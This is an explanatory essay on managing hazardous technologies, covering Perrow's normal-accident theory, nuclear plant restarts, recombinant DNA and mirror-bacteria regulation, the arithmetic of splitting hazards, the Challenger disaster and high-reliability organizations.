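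### The other reactor at Three Mile Island

The reactor that melted in 1979 had an undamaged twin, Unit 1, which ran until September 2019, more than 40 years after it entered commercial operation, according to the NRC. Its owner, Constellation, plans to restart it as the Crane Clean Energy Center. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from the 837-megawatt reactor for 20 years, World Nuclear News reported in *Crane Clean Energy Centre on track for ahead-of-schedule restart* (2025), and will use it to supply AI data centers. In July 2026 federal regulators said the plant was on track to produce electricity by the middle of 2027, according to Hall's *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026). World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that the environmental review ended in September with a finding of no significant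 impact.

It is one of three closed American plants, along with Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, whose owners are trying to revive them with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans. *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, explains that all three closed before their licenses ran out, largely because their electricity cost too much. Duane Arnold's customers expected to save $300 million by switching to wind and other cheaper sources. Then demand from data centers grew, and technology companies became willing to pay extra for large amounts of carbon-free power.

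So the owners closed these plants because the alternatives were cheap, and they want to reopen them because the alternatives now look more expensive. The cost of alternatives, one of Perrow's two axes, changed a lot in about five years, while reactors remained just as dangerous. A decision to abandon a technology has to either still make sense after changes like this or be reversible.

Reversing a decommissioning is difficult but apparently not hopeless. No commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began decommissioning it. Palisades is a candidate for restarting only because its new owner, Holtec, hadn't done anything irreversible when it stopped dismantling the plant. Owners who want to restart a plant have to rehire and retrain workers, check and repair old equipment, find fuel and get their licenses restored. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists,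 a group often critical of the nuclear industry, thinks enough spending on safety could make the plants fit to run, but he told the Associated Press that this spending wasn't happening. The plants' designers planned for the natural disasters of decades ago, and extreme weather is getting worse.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They were especially worried about putting genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumors into bacteria that might spread among people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk.

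The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory where staff worked carefully to a sealed one with its own air supply. Riskier work also had to use weakened bacteria that would have trouble surviving outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm.

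Researchers then tested the danger. In one experiment, they put the DNA of a virus that causes tumors in mice into laboratory bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The institutes relaxed the guidelines at the end of the 1970s and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice.

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse argue that American regulators handled dangerous technologies surprisingly well. They had started out assuming that the regulators had done badly, then noticed that the predicted catastrophes hadn't happened. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, and found common strategies. Regulators protected against the worst outcomes first, including by limiting the damage from problems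 they couldn't foresee. When they didn't know how large a danger was, they leaned toward assuming the worst, though less consistently than Morone and Woodhouse would have liked. Regulators also ran tests instead of waiting for accidents, and set priorities because there were too many risks to study them all.

The reason for emphasizing testing is that governments usually learn by trial and error, which works badly when a single error can harm millions of people or can't be undone. Trial and error is also slow. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, for example, took about 25 years to accumulate. Strict early limits let researchers make their errors on a small scale and discover them sooner.

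Morone and Woodhouse read the same period quite differently from Perrow. He saw Three Mile Island as a warning that the next accident might break the containment, but they saw a plant that did the public about as much harm as a car accident despite bad management, maintenance and design. They also counted thousands of recombinant DNA experiments without a known health problem, and thought the burden of proof had passed to the critics. Perrow still wanted tighter limits on this research, though he was writing after most of the restrictions had been relaxed.

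They recognized that their evidence doesn't rule out luck, or harm that takes decades to appear. The American chemical releases that could have been as bad as Bhopal suggest that luck was a major reason the country avoided catastrophe, at least for chemicals. Their claim also covers only the United States, and the Bhopal plant belonged to an American company. If the recombinant DNA experiments were never very dangerous, their record would have been clean under almost any rules.

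Nobody knew in 1975 whether the experiments were dangerous, and the restrictions delayed some research for a few years while people found out. With no restrictions, the first evidence of a real danger might have been an outbreak. A ban would have prevented many of the experiments that showed the fears were exaggerated, and patients would not have had the medicines that came out of the work.

The National Institutes of Health could also change course easily, because it only had to revise a document to lower the containment level for one kind of experiment and leave the others unchanged. Operators can't reopen part of a nuclear plant as a trial. But rules that are easy to loosen can also be loosened for bad reasons, such as pressure from companies with money at stake, so this flexibility is an advantage only if someone is doing the tests and paying attention to the results.

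### Mirror-image bacteria

For at least one technology, mirror-image bacteria, many of the scientists closest to the work now want something like Perrow's first option. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA of right-handed ones. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of these molecules, and a mirror-image bacterium would be made entirely of them.

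In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. They feared that immune systems would often fail to recognize the bacteria, which could then multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants (Axios, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"*, 2024). Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and that some signatories had spent years working toward creating them.

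Mirror bacteria fit Perrow's category of technologies to abandon better than nuclear power did. The worst case is enormous and might be impossible to contain, while society would lose very little by giving them up. The most promising use of mirror biology is in drugs, and chemists can already make mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. Unlike nuclear power, mirror bacteria don't supply anything people already depend on, so abandoning them doesn't require a replacement that might turn out to be worse.

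So far the restraint is almost entirely voluntary. Participants at a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, complained in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that no immediate moratorium had followed. Britain's research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and promises by scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria.

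No one can yet build a mirror cell, but laboratories have made some of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and put it within reach of more people, according to Science Focus. A ban will probably never be easier than it is now, while there is no industry to compensate and few laboratories to monitor. Since the danger comes from a mirror organism that can reproduce, governments could ban only the creation of one, let drug research continue, and reconsider if someone shows that the fear was mistaken.

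## What did Perrow advise for hazards that society keeps?

Society has kept nearly all the hazardous technologies Perrow wrote about, including the ones he wanted it to abandon. In his later work, he advised deconcentration, which means reducing the amount of hazardous material, population or economic power in any one place or organization, so that no single failure could do enormous harm. Over the same years, he came to blame many of the worst disasters on executives who ignored warnings. This view supports deconcentration, because if many organizations are badly led, it makes sense to limit what each of them can destroy. But it is hard to reconcile with his original case for abandoning technologies, which assumed that even good managers couldn't prevent the accidents.

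### Shrinking the targets

Perrow's *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) covers natural disasters, industrial accidents and terrorism in the United States. He complained that governments tried to prevent disasters, limit the damage and organize the response, but rarely considered making the targets smaller. He thought Americans had concentrated energy (anything that can explode, burn, poison or flood) too much. He thought the same of population, especially in risky areas and near stores of dangerous chemicals, and of economic and political power, such as the control a few companies had over electricity, food and software. Perrow thought concentrated power made the other two worse, because powerful companies could get deregulation that let them build up bigger stockpiles.

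One of Perrow's main examples was New Orleans, which had about 450,000 people before Hurricane Katrina in 2005. He thought the city could have been a third of that size and much easier to defend and evacuate. He blamed subsidized insurance and federal rebuilding money for encouraging people to settle in dangerous places. According to Understanding Society's *Thinking about disaster* (2011), a blog post on the book, one of his remedies was to make owners buy flood or earthquake insurance at a realistic price. People could still live by the sea, but fewer would if they had to pay for the risk.

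Perrow admitted that smaller targets don't protect against every hazard. An epidemic can reach a small town as well as a large one. Splitting up a stockpile helps only if a smaller release does less harm, and a tenth of a stock of germs can start the same epidemic as the whole stock. So deconcentration would do very little to reduce the danger from mirror bacteria, for example.

He also preferred modular systems to integrated ones. In a modular system, the parts are separate enough that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. One example he gave was the American textile industry of the nineteenth century. In New England, huge companies owned the mills, the water that drove them and the towns around them, and a fire, flood or slump could be disastrous. Around Philadelphia, the industry was just as large but consisted of small family firms. If one ran out of orders, its workers moved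 to another nearby.

Philadelphia's small firms did well for decades, but by the end of the century both industries were declining because of foreign competition and cheaper labor in the South. Modularity had protected the Philadelphia industry from the failure of any one firm, but not from something that hurt all of them at once.

### The arithmetic of splitting a hazard

Suppose one site stores 900 tons of chlorine and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of releasing all of it. On average, it loses 0.9 tons a year. Suppose the owner then divides the chlorine among ten widely separated sites of 90 tons, each with the same 1 in 1,000 chance. The average loss is still 0.9 tons a year, but accidents are ten times as frequent and each releases 90 tons instead of 900.

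So splitting a hazard replaces a rare large disaster with more frequent small ones, without reducing the average harm. It can still be worthwhile, because local hospitals might cope with a release of 90 tons but not one of 900, and an accident at one site gives the other nine a chance to fix the same fault.

Splitting the chlorine among ten sites also requires a much weaker value judgment than Germany's choice between coal and nuclear power did. The average harm is the same either way, so anyone who thinks a large disaster is even slightly worse than the same harm spread out should prefer ten sites, provided that splitting costs little.

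This assumes the small sites are as safe as the large one, which they may not be. A company with one big site can afford full-time safety engineers, and inspectors have only one place to visit. If each small site had a 1 in 500 chance of an accident, the average loss would double to 1.8 tons a year, and the choice would become much harder.

The calculation also assumes that the sites fail independently. If a tenth of each site's risk came from something that would hit all ten together, such as faulty valves from one supplier, each site's yearly chance of an accident would still be 1 in 1,000, but the chance of losing all 900 tons in a year would rise to 1 in 10,000.

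| Arrangement | Chance of any release in a year | Chance of losing all 900 tons in a year | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 tons |
| Ten independent sites | About 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 0.9 tons |
| Ten sites, a tenth of the risk shared | About 1 in 110 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 tons |
| Ten sites, half the risk shared | About 1 in 180 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.9 tons |

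Splitting a hazard across ten sites only halves the chance of the worst case if half the risk is shared, and achieves nothing if all of it is shared. The benefit therefore depends on how much the sites have in common, and distance is only part of that. Perrow saw this problem in Microsoft Windows, which he called a "monoculture" because a flaw in it could affect computers everywhere. AI products from different companies can likewise share the faults of one underlying model. In a 2008 draft, *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow argued that faulty code was most threatening to infrastructure when the software was integrated instead of modular. He also acknowledged that software failures hadn't yet been catastrophic for society.

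The Fukushima plant had six reactors on one site. In his column *来自福岛的教训* ("Lessons from Fukushima", 2011), Perrow wrote that this exposed all of them to the same loss of outside power and the same flooding of their emergency power supplies, "increasing the danger six-fold". He thought dispersing the reactors would have greatly reduced the risk at a small cost.

That is roughly right about the largest possible accident, but not about the average harm. Six reactors spread along the same coast could still flood, and a big enough tsunami might reach several of them. Dispersal would reduce the average harm only if some of the new sites were safer, for instance on higher ground.

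Perrow advised deconcentration only for hazards that people can divide, and each reactor would still hold a great deal of radioactive material in one place. In Times Higher Education's *A web of disasters waiting to occur* (2007), the disaster researcher Ben Wisner complained that *The Next Catastrophe* had dropped Perrow's call to abandon some technologies. But Perrow hadn't given up the idea, and he returned to it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011).

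### Chlorine in the cities

Chlorine gas travels through American cities in 90-ton tank cars. Perrow warned in *The Next Catastrophe* that a tornado, an accident or a bomb could disperse it and endanger up to seven million people. This figure is the number of people at risk rather than expected deaths, because a gas cloud drifts with the wind and wouldn't reach everyone.

Perrow wanted railroads to carry less chlorine in each shipment and keep it away from major cities, according to Stockton's 2007 review of his book in *Book Review*. The government's rail freight plan that year instead proposed secure storage areas, faster movement and fewer unattended tank cars, which would have cost the railroads less.

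Smaller shipments have the same effect as smaller sites. If each load is a tenth as large, there are ten times as many loads, and the average harm stays about the same. Sending trains around a city can reduce that harm. If a detour doubles the distance but passes a tenth as many people per mile, and the risk of an accident is proportional to distance, the average harm falls by about 80 percent.

The people along the new route are worse off, though. The reviewer for American Scientist (2008) extended this objection to Perrow's whole program, arguing that lower density just moves the risk to other places, other times or other parts of the economy. The objection is serious for any dangerous material that people still need, because somebody has to live near it. But it is too sweeping, since a family that moves off a floodplain is safer and hasn't passed its flood risk to anyone else.

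A water plant can avoid much of the problem by not using chlorine gas. Soon after the September 11 attacks, Washington's Blue Plains sewage plant switched to sodium hypochlorite, a strong liquid bleach. Unlike splitting a stockpile, this removed the plant's worst possible chlorine accident without creating more frequent small ones. Some of the danger may have moved elsewhere, because manufacturers usually make bleach from chlorine. But if the same factory makes the chlorine and the bleach, no tank car of chlorine has to cross a city to reach the water plant.

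American regulators have wavered on whether companies must look for substitutes like this. In February 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule requiring some facilities to identify safer technologies and chemicals. The requirement was aimed at oil refineries and chemical manufacturers, so it would not have made water plants give up chlorine gas. In March 2025, under a new administration, the agency announced it was reconsidering the rule.

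The EPA proposed weakening the rule in February 2026 and took comments until April 10, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Pushes Common Sense for Chemical Risk Prevention* (2026). Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* explains that existing refineries and chemical plants would no longer have to analyze the alternatives or adopt any of them. The analysis would still be required for some new processes, according to the law firm Williams Mullen. The proposal could also roll back workers' authority to stop work and their right to report hazards anonymously, according to Haynes Boone's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*.

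Keeping the requirement for new processes makes some sense, because a design is cheapest to change before anyone builds it. But people already live near the existing plants, and Perrow wanted to shrink the stockpiles there.

### Who would do the splitting?

Perrow expected organizations to keep failing. Workers and managers make mistakes, executives knowingly make harmful choices, regulators don't enforce the rules, and legislators don't write the rules the country needs. He hoped for some improvement but didn't want to depend on it, so he recommended "reducing the damage that organizations can do by reducing their size".

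In *Risky business*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Lewis Branscomb pointed out that if executives have other priorities and governments won't regulate, nobody will break up the stockpiles either. He thought government and industry should build more trust and share more information. He also argued that market forces wouldn't lead companies to invest heavily in safety unless they could be sure of competing on equal terms.

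Perrow, too, doubted that Congress would act against a chemical industry that paid for so many election campaigns, and he wanted full public financing of campaigns, or at least strict spending limits. Stockton thought these reforms unlikely, but noted that Congress was already acting without them. In the summer of 2007, both houses voted to let states regulate chemical plants more strictly than the federal government did, despite opposition from the industry and the Bush administration. Stockton suspected that the measure's supporters won by presenting it as a matter of national security.

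Branscomb's objection is a good one, but it applies less to deconcentration than to ordinary regulation. A law that breaks up a stockpile has to pass only once, and after that safety depends less on inspectors doing a good job every year. Perrow's example from finance suggests how long such a law can last. After the Great Depression, the United States made banks separate their ordinary lending from their riskier investment business. The separation survived many changes of government and many bad managers until 1999, when Congress, under pressure from the industry, let one company do both again.

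### When executives ignore warnings

Perrow attributed some disasters to executive failure, meaning leaders' decisions to ignore warnings or cut safety. He put Chernobyl, Fukushima and BP's Gulf of Mexico oil spill in this category, and he explained the 2008 financial crisis in much the same way. He wrote that complexity and tight coupling had aided these disasters but hadn't caused them. He didn't count them as normal accidents, because he thought the people in charge had not tried hard to be safe.

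In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), Perrow rejected other sociologists' use of his theory to explain the financial crisis. Banks were complex and tightly coupled, but he argued that the people running them knew what risks they were imposing on their companies, their clients and the public, and that complexity mostly made it easier to deceive people. He also rejected the idea that bankers were victims of a mistaken ideology, because he thought they had shaped the ideology to serve themselves.

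To blame executives in the way Perrow wanted, one has to show that they understood the danger and went ahead anyway. By his own argument about hindsight at Three Mile Island, it isn't enough to show that somebody had warned them. The evidence for this understanding is fairly good for some of the bankers. Goldman Sachs, for example, was betting against the same kind of loans it was selling to clients.

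Fukushima is a more mixed case. Twenty months after the accident, the plant's owner, TEPCO, admitted that it had chosen to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations, and trained its workers poorly. But in his column on Fukushima, Perrow also describes a Japanese safety commission that in 2006 considered the danger of a tsunami and concluded that the reactors' strong containment would prevent damage to the nuclear part of a plant. That was a terrible misjudgment, but by Perrow's account the commission may well have believed its conclusion.

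### Does the case for abandonment survive?

If better executives could have prevented Chernobyl and Fukushima, these accidents don't show that nuclear power is impossible to run safely. They add to Perrow's case for abandoning it only if society can't count on good management, which is a different premise from his original one.

This premise is reasonable, and many people will find it easier to believe than the original one. Suppose a well-run plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year and a badly run one has a 1 in 100 chance. If only 5 percent of a country's plants are badly run, they account for about 84 percent of its total risk. Plants also run for decades, and a good owner may sell to a bad one.

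But the new premise leads less directly to abandonment. If most of the risk comes from a few bad operators, a regulator who could find them and shut them down would remove most of it, an option the old argument didn't leave. Perrow would answer that regulators often can't find these operators or don't dare to close them. That is sometimes true, but it varies a lot between countries and industries. A government with a strong, independent regulator could accept everything he wrote about executives and reasonably keep its reactors.

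The new premise also covers far more technologies. Bad executives can cause a disaster with a simple machine as well as a complex one, so complexity and tight coupling no longer determine which technologies to give up. These two properties still matter because they make failures harder to stop and deception easier, but the decision now depends mostly on how large the worst accident could be and what the alternatives cost.

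### Challenger without villains

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying another disaster that at first looked like executive failure. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of the booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned against launching in the cold. The official inquiry suggested that NASA's managers had broken safety rules to stay on schedule.

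Vaughan began with the same suspicion. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls that she was looking for an example of organizational misconduct and chose *Challenger* because the official report described rule violations. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked the most controversial violations against NASA's documents and found that the managers had been following the rules. She dropped her hypothesis and started again, reviewing nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters.

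The engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings, but hot gas eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They thought they had found and fixed the cause, and the next flight came back undamaged. When the damage returned, tests indicated that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed, so they classed the risk as acceptable. Over the following years, they accepted more and more damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning the gradual acceptance of a departure from safety standards because it has not yet caused a disaster.

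Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage, but senior officials relied on the engineers' analysis to judge how serious it was. The shuttle was experimental and something unexpected happened on every flight, so one more problem didn't stand out. Money was short, and NASA halted flights only for clear dangers.

On the night before the Challenger launch, 34 people in three places discussed the cold by telephone, as Vaughan describes in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024). Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, but some of their charts contradicted that limit, and NASA's managers objected. Thiokol's group left the call to confer, and four of its managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. When NASA then asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. The engineers didn't know that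 many people at the other sites supported them and were preparing to cancel the launch. It was 36 degrees at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had argued hardest against launching, read Vaughan's draft and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." His objection was reasonable, because the four managers could have stood by their engineers, and an explanation in which everybody conforms makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. But Vaughan's account explains how competent people who wanted the shuttle to return safely could approve the launch, which Perrow's account of executives doesn't.

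### Different causes, different remedies

Perrow's diagnosis and Vaughan's lead to different remedies. If executives knowingly risk other people's lives, as Perrow thought, it makes sense to deter them. Perrow asked for stronger regulation and less concentrated corporate power. His diagnosis also supports legal liability, so that executives would expect to pay for the harm they cause.

Vaughan doubts that punishment prevents disasters like *Challenger*. She argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that deterrence assumes people weigh the consequences of misconduct before choosing it. NASA's managers believed that the shuttle was safe enough to fly and that they were following the rules, so the threat of prison would have given them little reason to act differently. The threat might also have made engineers more reluctant to write down their doubts.

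NASA's next disaster was a partial test of this, and it showed that replacing managers was not enough. After the *Challenger* disaster, the managers responsible for the launch moved to other jobs or retired early. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way home, killing another crew of seven, after a piece of foam insulation had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

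NASA never fully tried Vaughan's remedies, so the second accident doesn't prove that they would have worked. The *Challenger* inquiry had called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office, but the safety staff at each center still got their money from the programs they were checking. Budget cuts then reduced their numbers. Vaughan worked for the board that investigated *Columbia*. The board again recommended independent funding and authority, and also told Congress and the White House to take responsibility for the pressure they had put on the agency. Vaughan has also suggested that organizations bring in outside researchers to study their habits, and replace the researchers every year before they get used to the place.

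She found a more successful example in air traffic control, which also had tight budgets. In 2004 controllers in Boston moved into a big new room where they could no longer hear each other properly, and had to combine their work with that of a smaller facility. Controllers, managers and union representatives redesigned the room and divided up the airspace so that people could work at the level they had mastered. Since the 1990s, controllers had had a legal right to help shape such changes, while NASA's engineers could only object and hope someone listened. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NASA, since controllers handle ordinary aircraft all day and NASA was flying an experimental vehicle a few times a year.

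It's often hard to know in advance whether an organization's leaders are hiding a danger or have stopped seeing it. Fines and prison sentences are useful mainly against leaders who are hiding one. A safety office that can run its own tests and halt the work can catch both problems, if it is independent. Splitting up the hazard also helps in both cases, because keeping 90 tons of chlorine at each of ten sites limits the damage from an accident at any one of them. But ten sites under the same careless management share a cause of failure, which is a good reason to divide the ownership too.

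## What does the high-reliability school tell an organization to do?

The high-reliability school tells an organization to search for small failures, distrust its own first explanations, and let whoever knows most make the urgent decisions. This advice is based on what the Berkeley researchers saw on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control centers in the 1980s. The researchers set out to describe these organizations, and most were wary of telling others to copy them.

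### On the deck and at the radar screen

*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, is one of the best-known accounts of the fieldwork. Its title refers to the gap between the organizations' records and what theorists expected of them.

A jet landing on a carrier has to catch one of a few steel cables with a hook. Before it arrives, sailors set the braking force on the cables for that aircraft's weight. Too little force can let the plane run off the end of the deck, and too much can damage it. The pilot opens the throttle at touchdown in case the hook misses and the plane has to take off again. At busy times, the crew then has about a minute to free the hook, move the plane and reset the cable before the next plane lands.

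La Porte and Consolini reported about 16,000 of these landings in a six-month deployment, or nearly 90 a day. Aircraft touched each other in about 1 of every 7,000 moves around the crowded deck. Even if each landing led to just two moves, that would mean four or five contacts per deployment. So the crews made mistakes, but very few for the amount of work they did.

They also checked each other constantly. Roberts describes a "buddy system" in which a second crew member watched the first. The carriers used twenty different communication devices, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice, so a warning could reach people in several ways.

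Air traffic controllers helped each other less formally. Each controller is responsible for the planes in one block of airspace. When one controller's traffic became heavy, colleagues gathered around the screen and looked for planes that might come too close together. They drifted away when the traffic thinned.

La Porte and Consolini concluded that these organizations had three structures of authority. In routine work, people followed rank and written procedures. At high tempo, they deferred to whoever had the relevant skill, so an experienced petty officer might in effect direct a young lieutenant. In emergencies, they took on roles that everyone had rehearsed. The crews had trained together enough to recognize each change without an announcement.

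The Berkeley researchers also found that even the most junior sailor on deck could suspend flight operations without asking a superior, and was expected to do so if they saw a danger. Officers might question the decision later, but they wouldn't punish a sailor for an honest mistake. This is an example of stop authority, the power of a named person or body to halt an activity without others' agreement.

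Letting authority shift with the pace of work is a good answer to Perrow's argument about control, but a weaker one to his account of Three Mile Island. Authority can pass to the person who knows most only if someone present knows enough and the others can tell who that is. At Three Mile Island, the engineers who had foreseen the operators' mistake weren't in the control room.

### How the description became advice

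The Berkeley group had what Bourrier calls a "no recommendations policy". La Porte would discuss anything that managers or regulators wanted to raise, but he thought an academic's job was to understand these organizations, not to design them. Rochlin worried that the label "high reliability" sounded like a fixed standard that an organization had met, and wrote that "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

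The researchers also had a practical reason for caution. They saw how the organizations worked in the 1980s but knew little about how they had come to work that way, so they couldn't easily tell which habits mattered. Roberts illustrates this with a story, probably untrue, about an American gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one soldier stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that he was holding the horses. Anyone who copied a successful crew's whole routine would have copied this obsolete habit too.

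Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, did more than anyone to turn their findings into general principles. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) shifted the emphasis from how the organizations were structured to what their people noticed and did from moment to moment. It describes five processes that together produce what it calls mindfulness, a detailed awareness of what is happening and the ability to act on it.

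Management books then recommended the five processes to nearly all organizations. *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) opens with examples such as faulty Intel chips, an unpopular new Coca-Cola formula and contaminated spinach. Most companies with problems like these wouldn't meet Rochlin's criteria for a high-reliability organization.

Hospitals became interested in high reliability after *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report from the American Institute of Medicine, drew attention to how many patients died from preventable errors. In *High-Reliability Health Care* (2013), Chassin and Loeb of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, gave hospitals a framework for assessing their own progress. They wrote that no hospital had yet achieved consistent excellence throughout. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues,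 2026) reviews a decade of research on whether adopting the principles makes patients and staff safer.

### A fire in New Mexico

*Managing the Unexpected* explains the principles through the example of a planned burn. On the evening of May 4, 2000, a crew began burning grass in Bandelier National Monument, New Mexico, intending to clear 300 acres so that a later wildfire would have less fuel. The fire escaped the next day, and on May 7 winds of up to 50 miles per hour drove it toward the town of Los Alamos and its national laboratory. It burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes and caused about $1 billion in damage.

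The first principle, preoccupation with failure, means treating any lapse as a possible symptom of something wrong with the whole system. There were several lapses at Bandelier. Four planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks. On the first night, the crew had trouble putting out the inner edge of the strip they were burning as a firebreak, so they let it burn. Around midnight the man in charge, Mike Powell, sent most of the crew down the mountain because they seemed exhausted, which left six people to hold the fire. Powell did look for help, but he got only two more people by morning. None of this was a disaster in itself, but the book advises responding strongly to weak signals like these, while they are still easy to deal with.

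To do that, an organization has to hear about its lapses. Weick and colleagues describe a sailor who reported losing a tool on a carrier. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the report grounded all the aircraft, and the sailor received a commendation. They also cite a study by Amy Edmondson that found better-led nursing units reported more errors because their nurses felt freer to admit them. So a manager who rewards a unit for reporting fewer errors may only be teaching its staff to hide them.

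The second principle is reluctance to simplify. Powell had rated the complexity of the burn by scoring its hazards from 1 to 3 and adding up the scores. He should have used a scale of 1, 3 and 5, but someone had posted the wrong scale on the internet and none of the five federal agencies that managed wildland had noticed. His total suggested low to moderate complexity. With the right scale, the same judgments would have produced a rating of moderate to high, which called for more firefighters and possibly a more qualified leader. The planners had also finished the ratings weeks before the burn, and nobody revised them on the day.

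An organization that is reluctant to simplify asks people with different backgrounds to look at the same problem, and searches for evidence that its current explanation is wrong. In *Managing the Unexpected*, a short article with the same title as their book, Weick and Sutcliffe warn that plans can lead people to try to make an unfamiliar event fit the response they have prepared. People should worry a little when an event looks familiar. NASA's managers described the foam that struck *Columbia* as "almost in-family", meaning that they thought they largely understood it.

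Sensitivity to operations, the third principle, means knowing what is happening on the front line right now, even when it differs from the plan. The controllers watching a colleague's screen were doing this. Managers do it by following the work closely, leaving most decisions to the people doing it, and stepping in if they see something about to go wrong. This leaves less time for strategy, but Weick and Sutcliffe tell managers who complain about "fighting fires all day" that it may be one of the best uses of their time.

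The other two principles mostly concern containing trouble after it starts. Commitment to resilience means being able to recover from surprises that nobody prevented. Weick and Sutcliffe suggest rotating people through different jobs and teaching them extra skills, so that they can fill in for one another. They also advise preparing for the next surprise as soon as the last one is over. Bandelier had little of this spare capacity. A fresh crew promised for nine in the morning arrived at eleven, and a helicopter came without a bucket to carry water.

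The last principle, deference to expertise, turns the carrier crews' high-tempo habit into a rule. It appeared in the 1999 paper as "underspecification of structures". At three in the morning Powell, who could see the fire, asked the regional dispatch center for twenty more firefighters by seven. The dispatcher needed approval from a supervisor, who came in at seven. Once the center was answering its phone again, officials argued over who would pay. A company following this principle would decide beforehand which front-line requests need no approval and set aside money for them.

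Deference to expertise can conflict with reluctance to simplify, since people are supposed to trust the expert and also keep doubting. Practice on the carrier suggests a way to combine them. Anyone could challenge the facts, and even the most junior sailor could stop the work, but someone with the relevant skill decided what to do next.

Perrow's point about hindsight applies to this analysis too, since many planned burns must have had a tired crew or a slow dispatcher without destroying a town. The wrong rating scale is better evidence, because anyone could have found that mistake before the fire by comparing the posted scale with the official one.

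Perrow would also have asked whether to light a fire so near a town and a nuclear weapons laboratory. The five principles don't address that question, and more alertness on the mountain couldn't have settled it. The decision is hard because leaving the dead wood in place makes a future wildfire more dangerous.

### What the principles leave out

The five principles omit the most expensive practice the Berkeley researchers saw, which was giving people the authority to stop operations. Deference to expertise can be read as including this, but a company can easily encourage people to report problems while leaving the decision to stop to senior managers. On the carrier, reporting the lost tool mattered because flying then stopped.

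The principles also treat an organization's structure as less important than the alertness of its members. Bourrier studied four nuclear plants and found that workers often departed informally from procedures at some but rarely at others. She attributed the difference to how each plant organized its work. If she is right, telling workers to be more attentive will do little where the official procedures are impractical. The organization has to rewrite the procedures or give workers a quick way to change them.

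### "Must Accidents Happen?"

In *Must Accidents Happen?* (2001), Karlene Roberts and the engineer Robert Bea replied to Perrow that managers can do a great deal to prevent the accidents he considered normal. They drew three lessons from high-reliability organizations.

The first is to search aggressively for what the organization doesn't know. That includes training people to spot anomalies and studying near misses as well as accidents. The second is to design rewards that take account of what failures cost and what reliability is worth. A plant manager who gets a bonus for output but nothing for preventing accidents has a reason to postpone maintenance. The third is to explain to everyone what the organization is trying to do and how their work fits in, because people who know only their own jobs can't see how a small change might endanger someone else. *When systems fail* (2002), a companion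 article by Roberts and Bea, emphasizes the tension between efficiency and reliability and uses four cases to contrast organizations that handled it well with ones that didn't.

The advice about rewards is the most useful of the three because it addresses one of Perrow's concerns. But it depends on executives, the people he trusted least, because they usually design the bonuses. An executive who profits from cutting safety is unlikely to adopt a system that penalizes doing so. At such a company, the advice is better directed at the board, insurers or regulators.

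Perrow had already accepted that good management makes accidents rarer, so the article doesn't refute him. Weick and colleagues went further and argued that mindful people can change the two properties that produce normal accidents, complexity and tight coupling. People who understand a system better are surprised less often by its complexity, and people who can interrupt and redirect a process in effect loosen its coupling.

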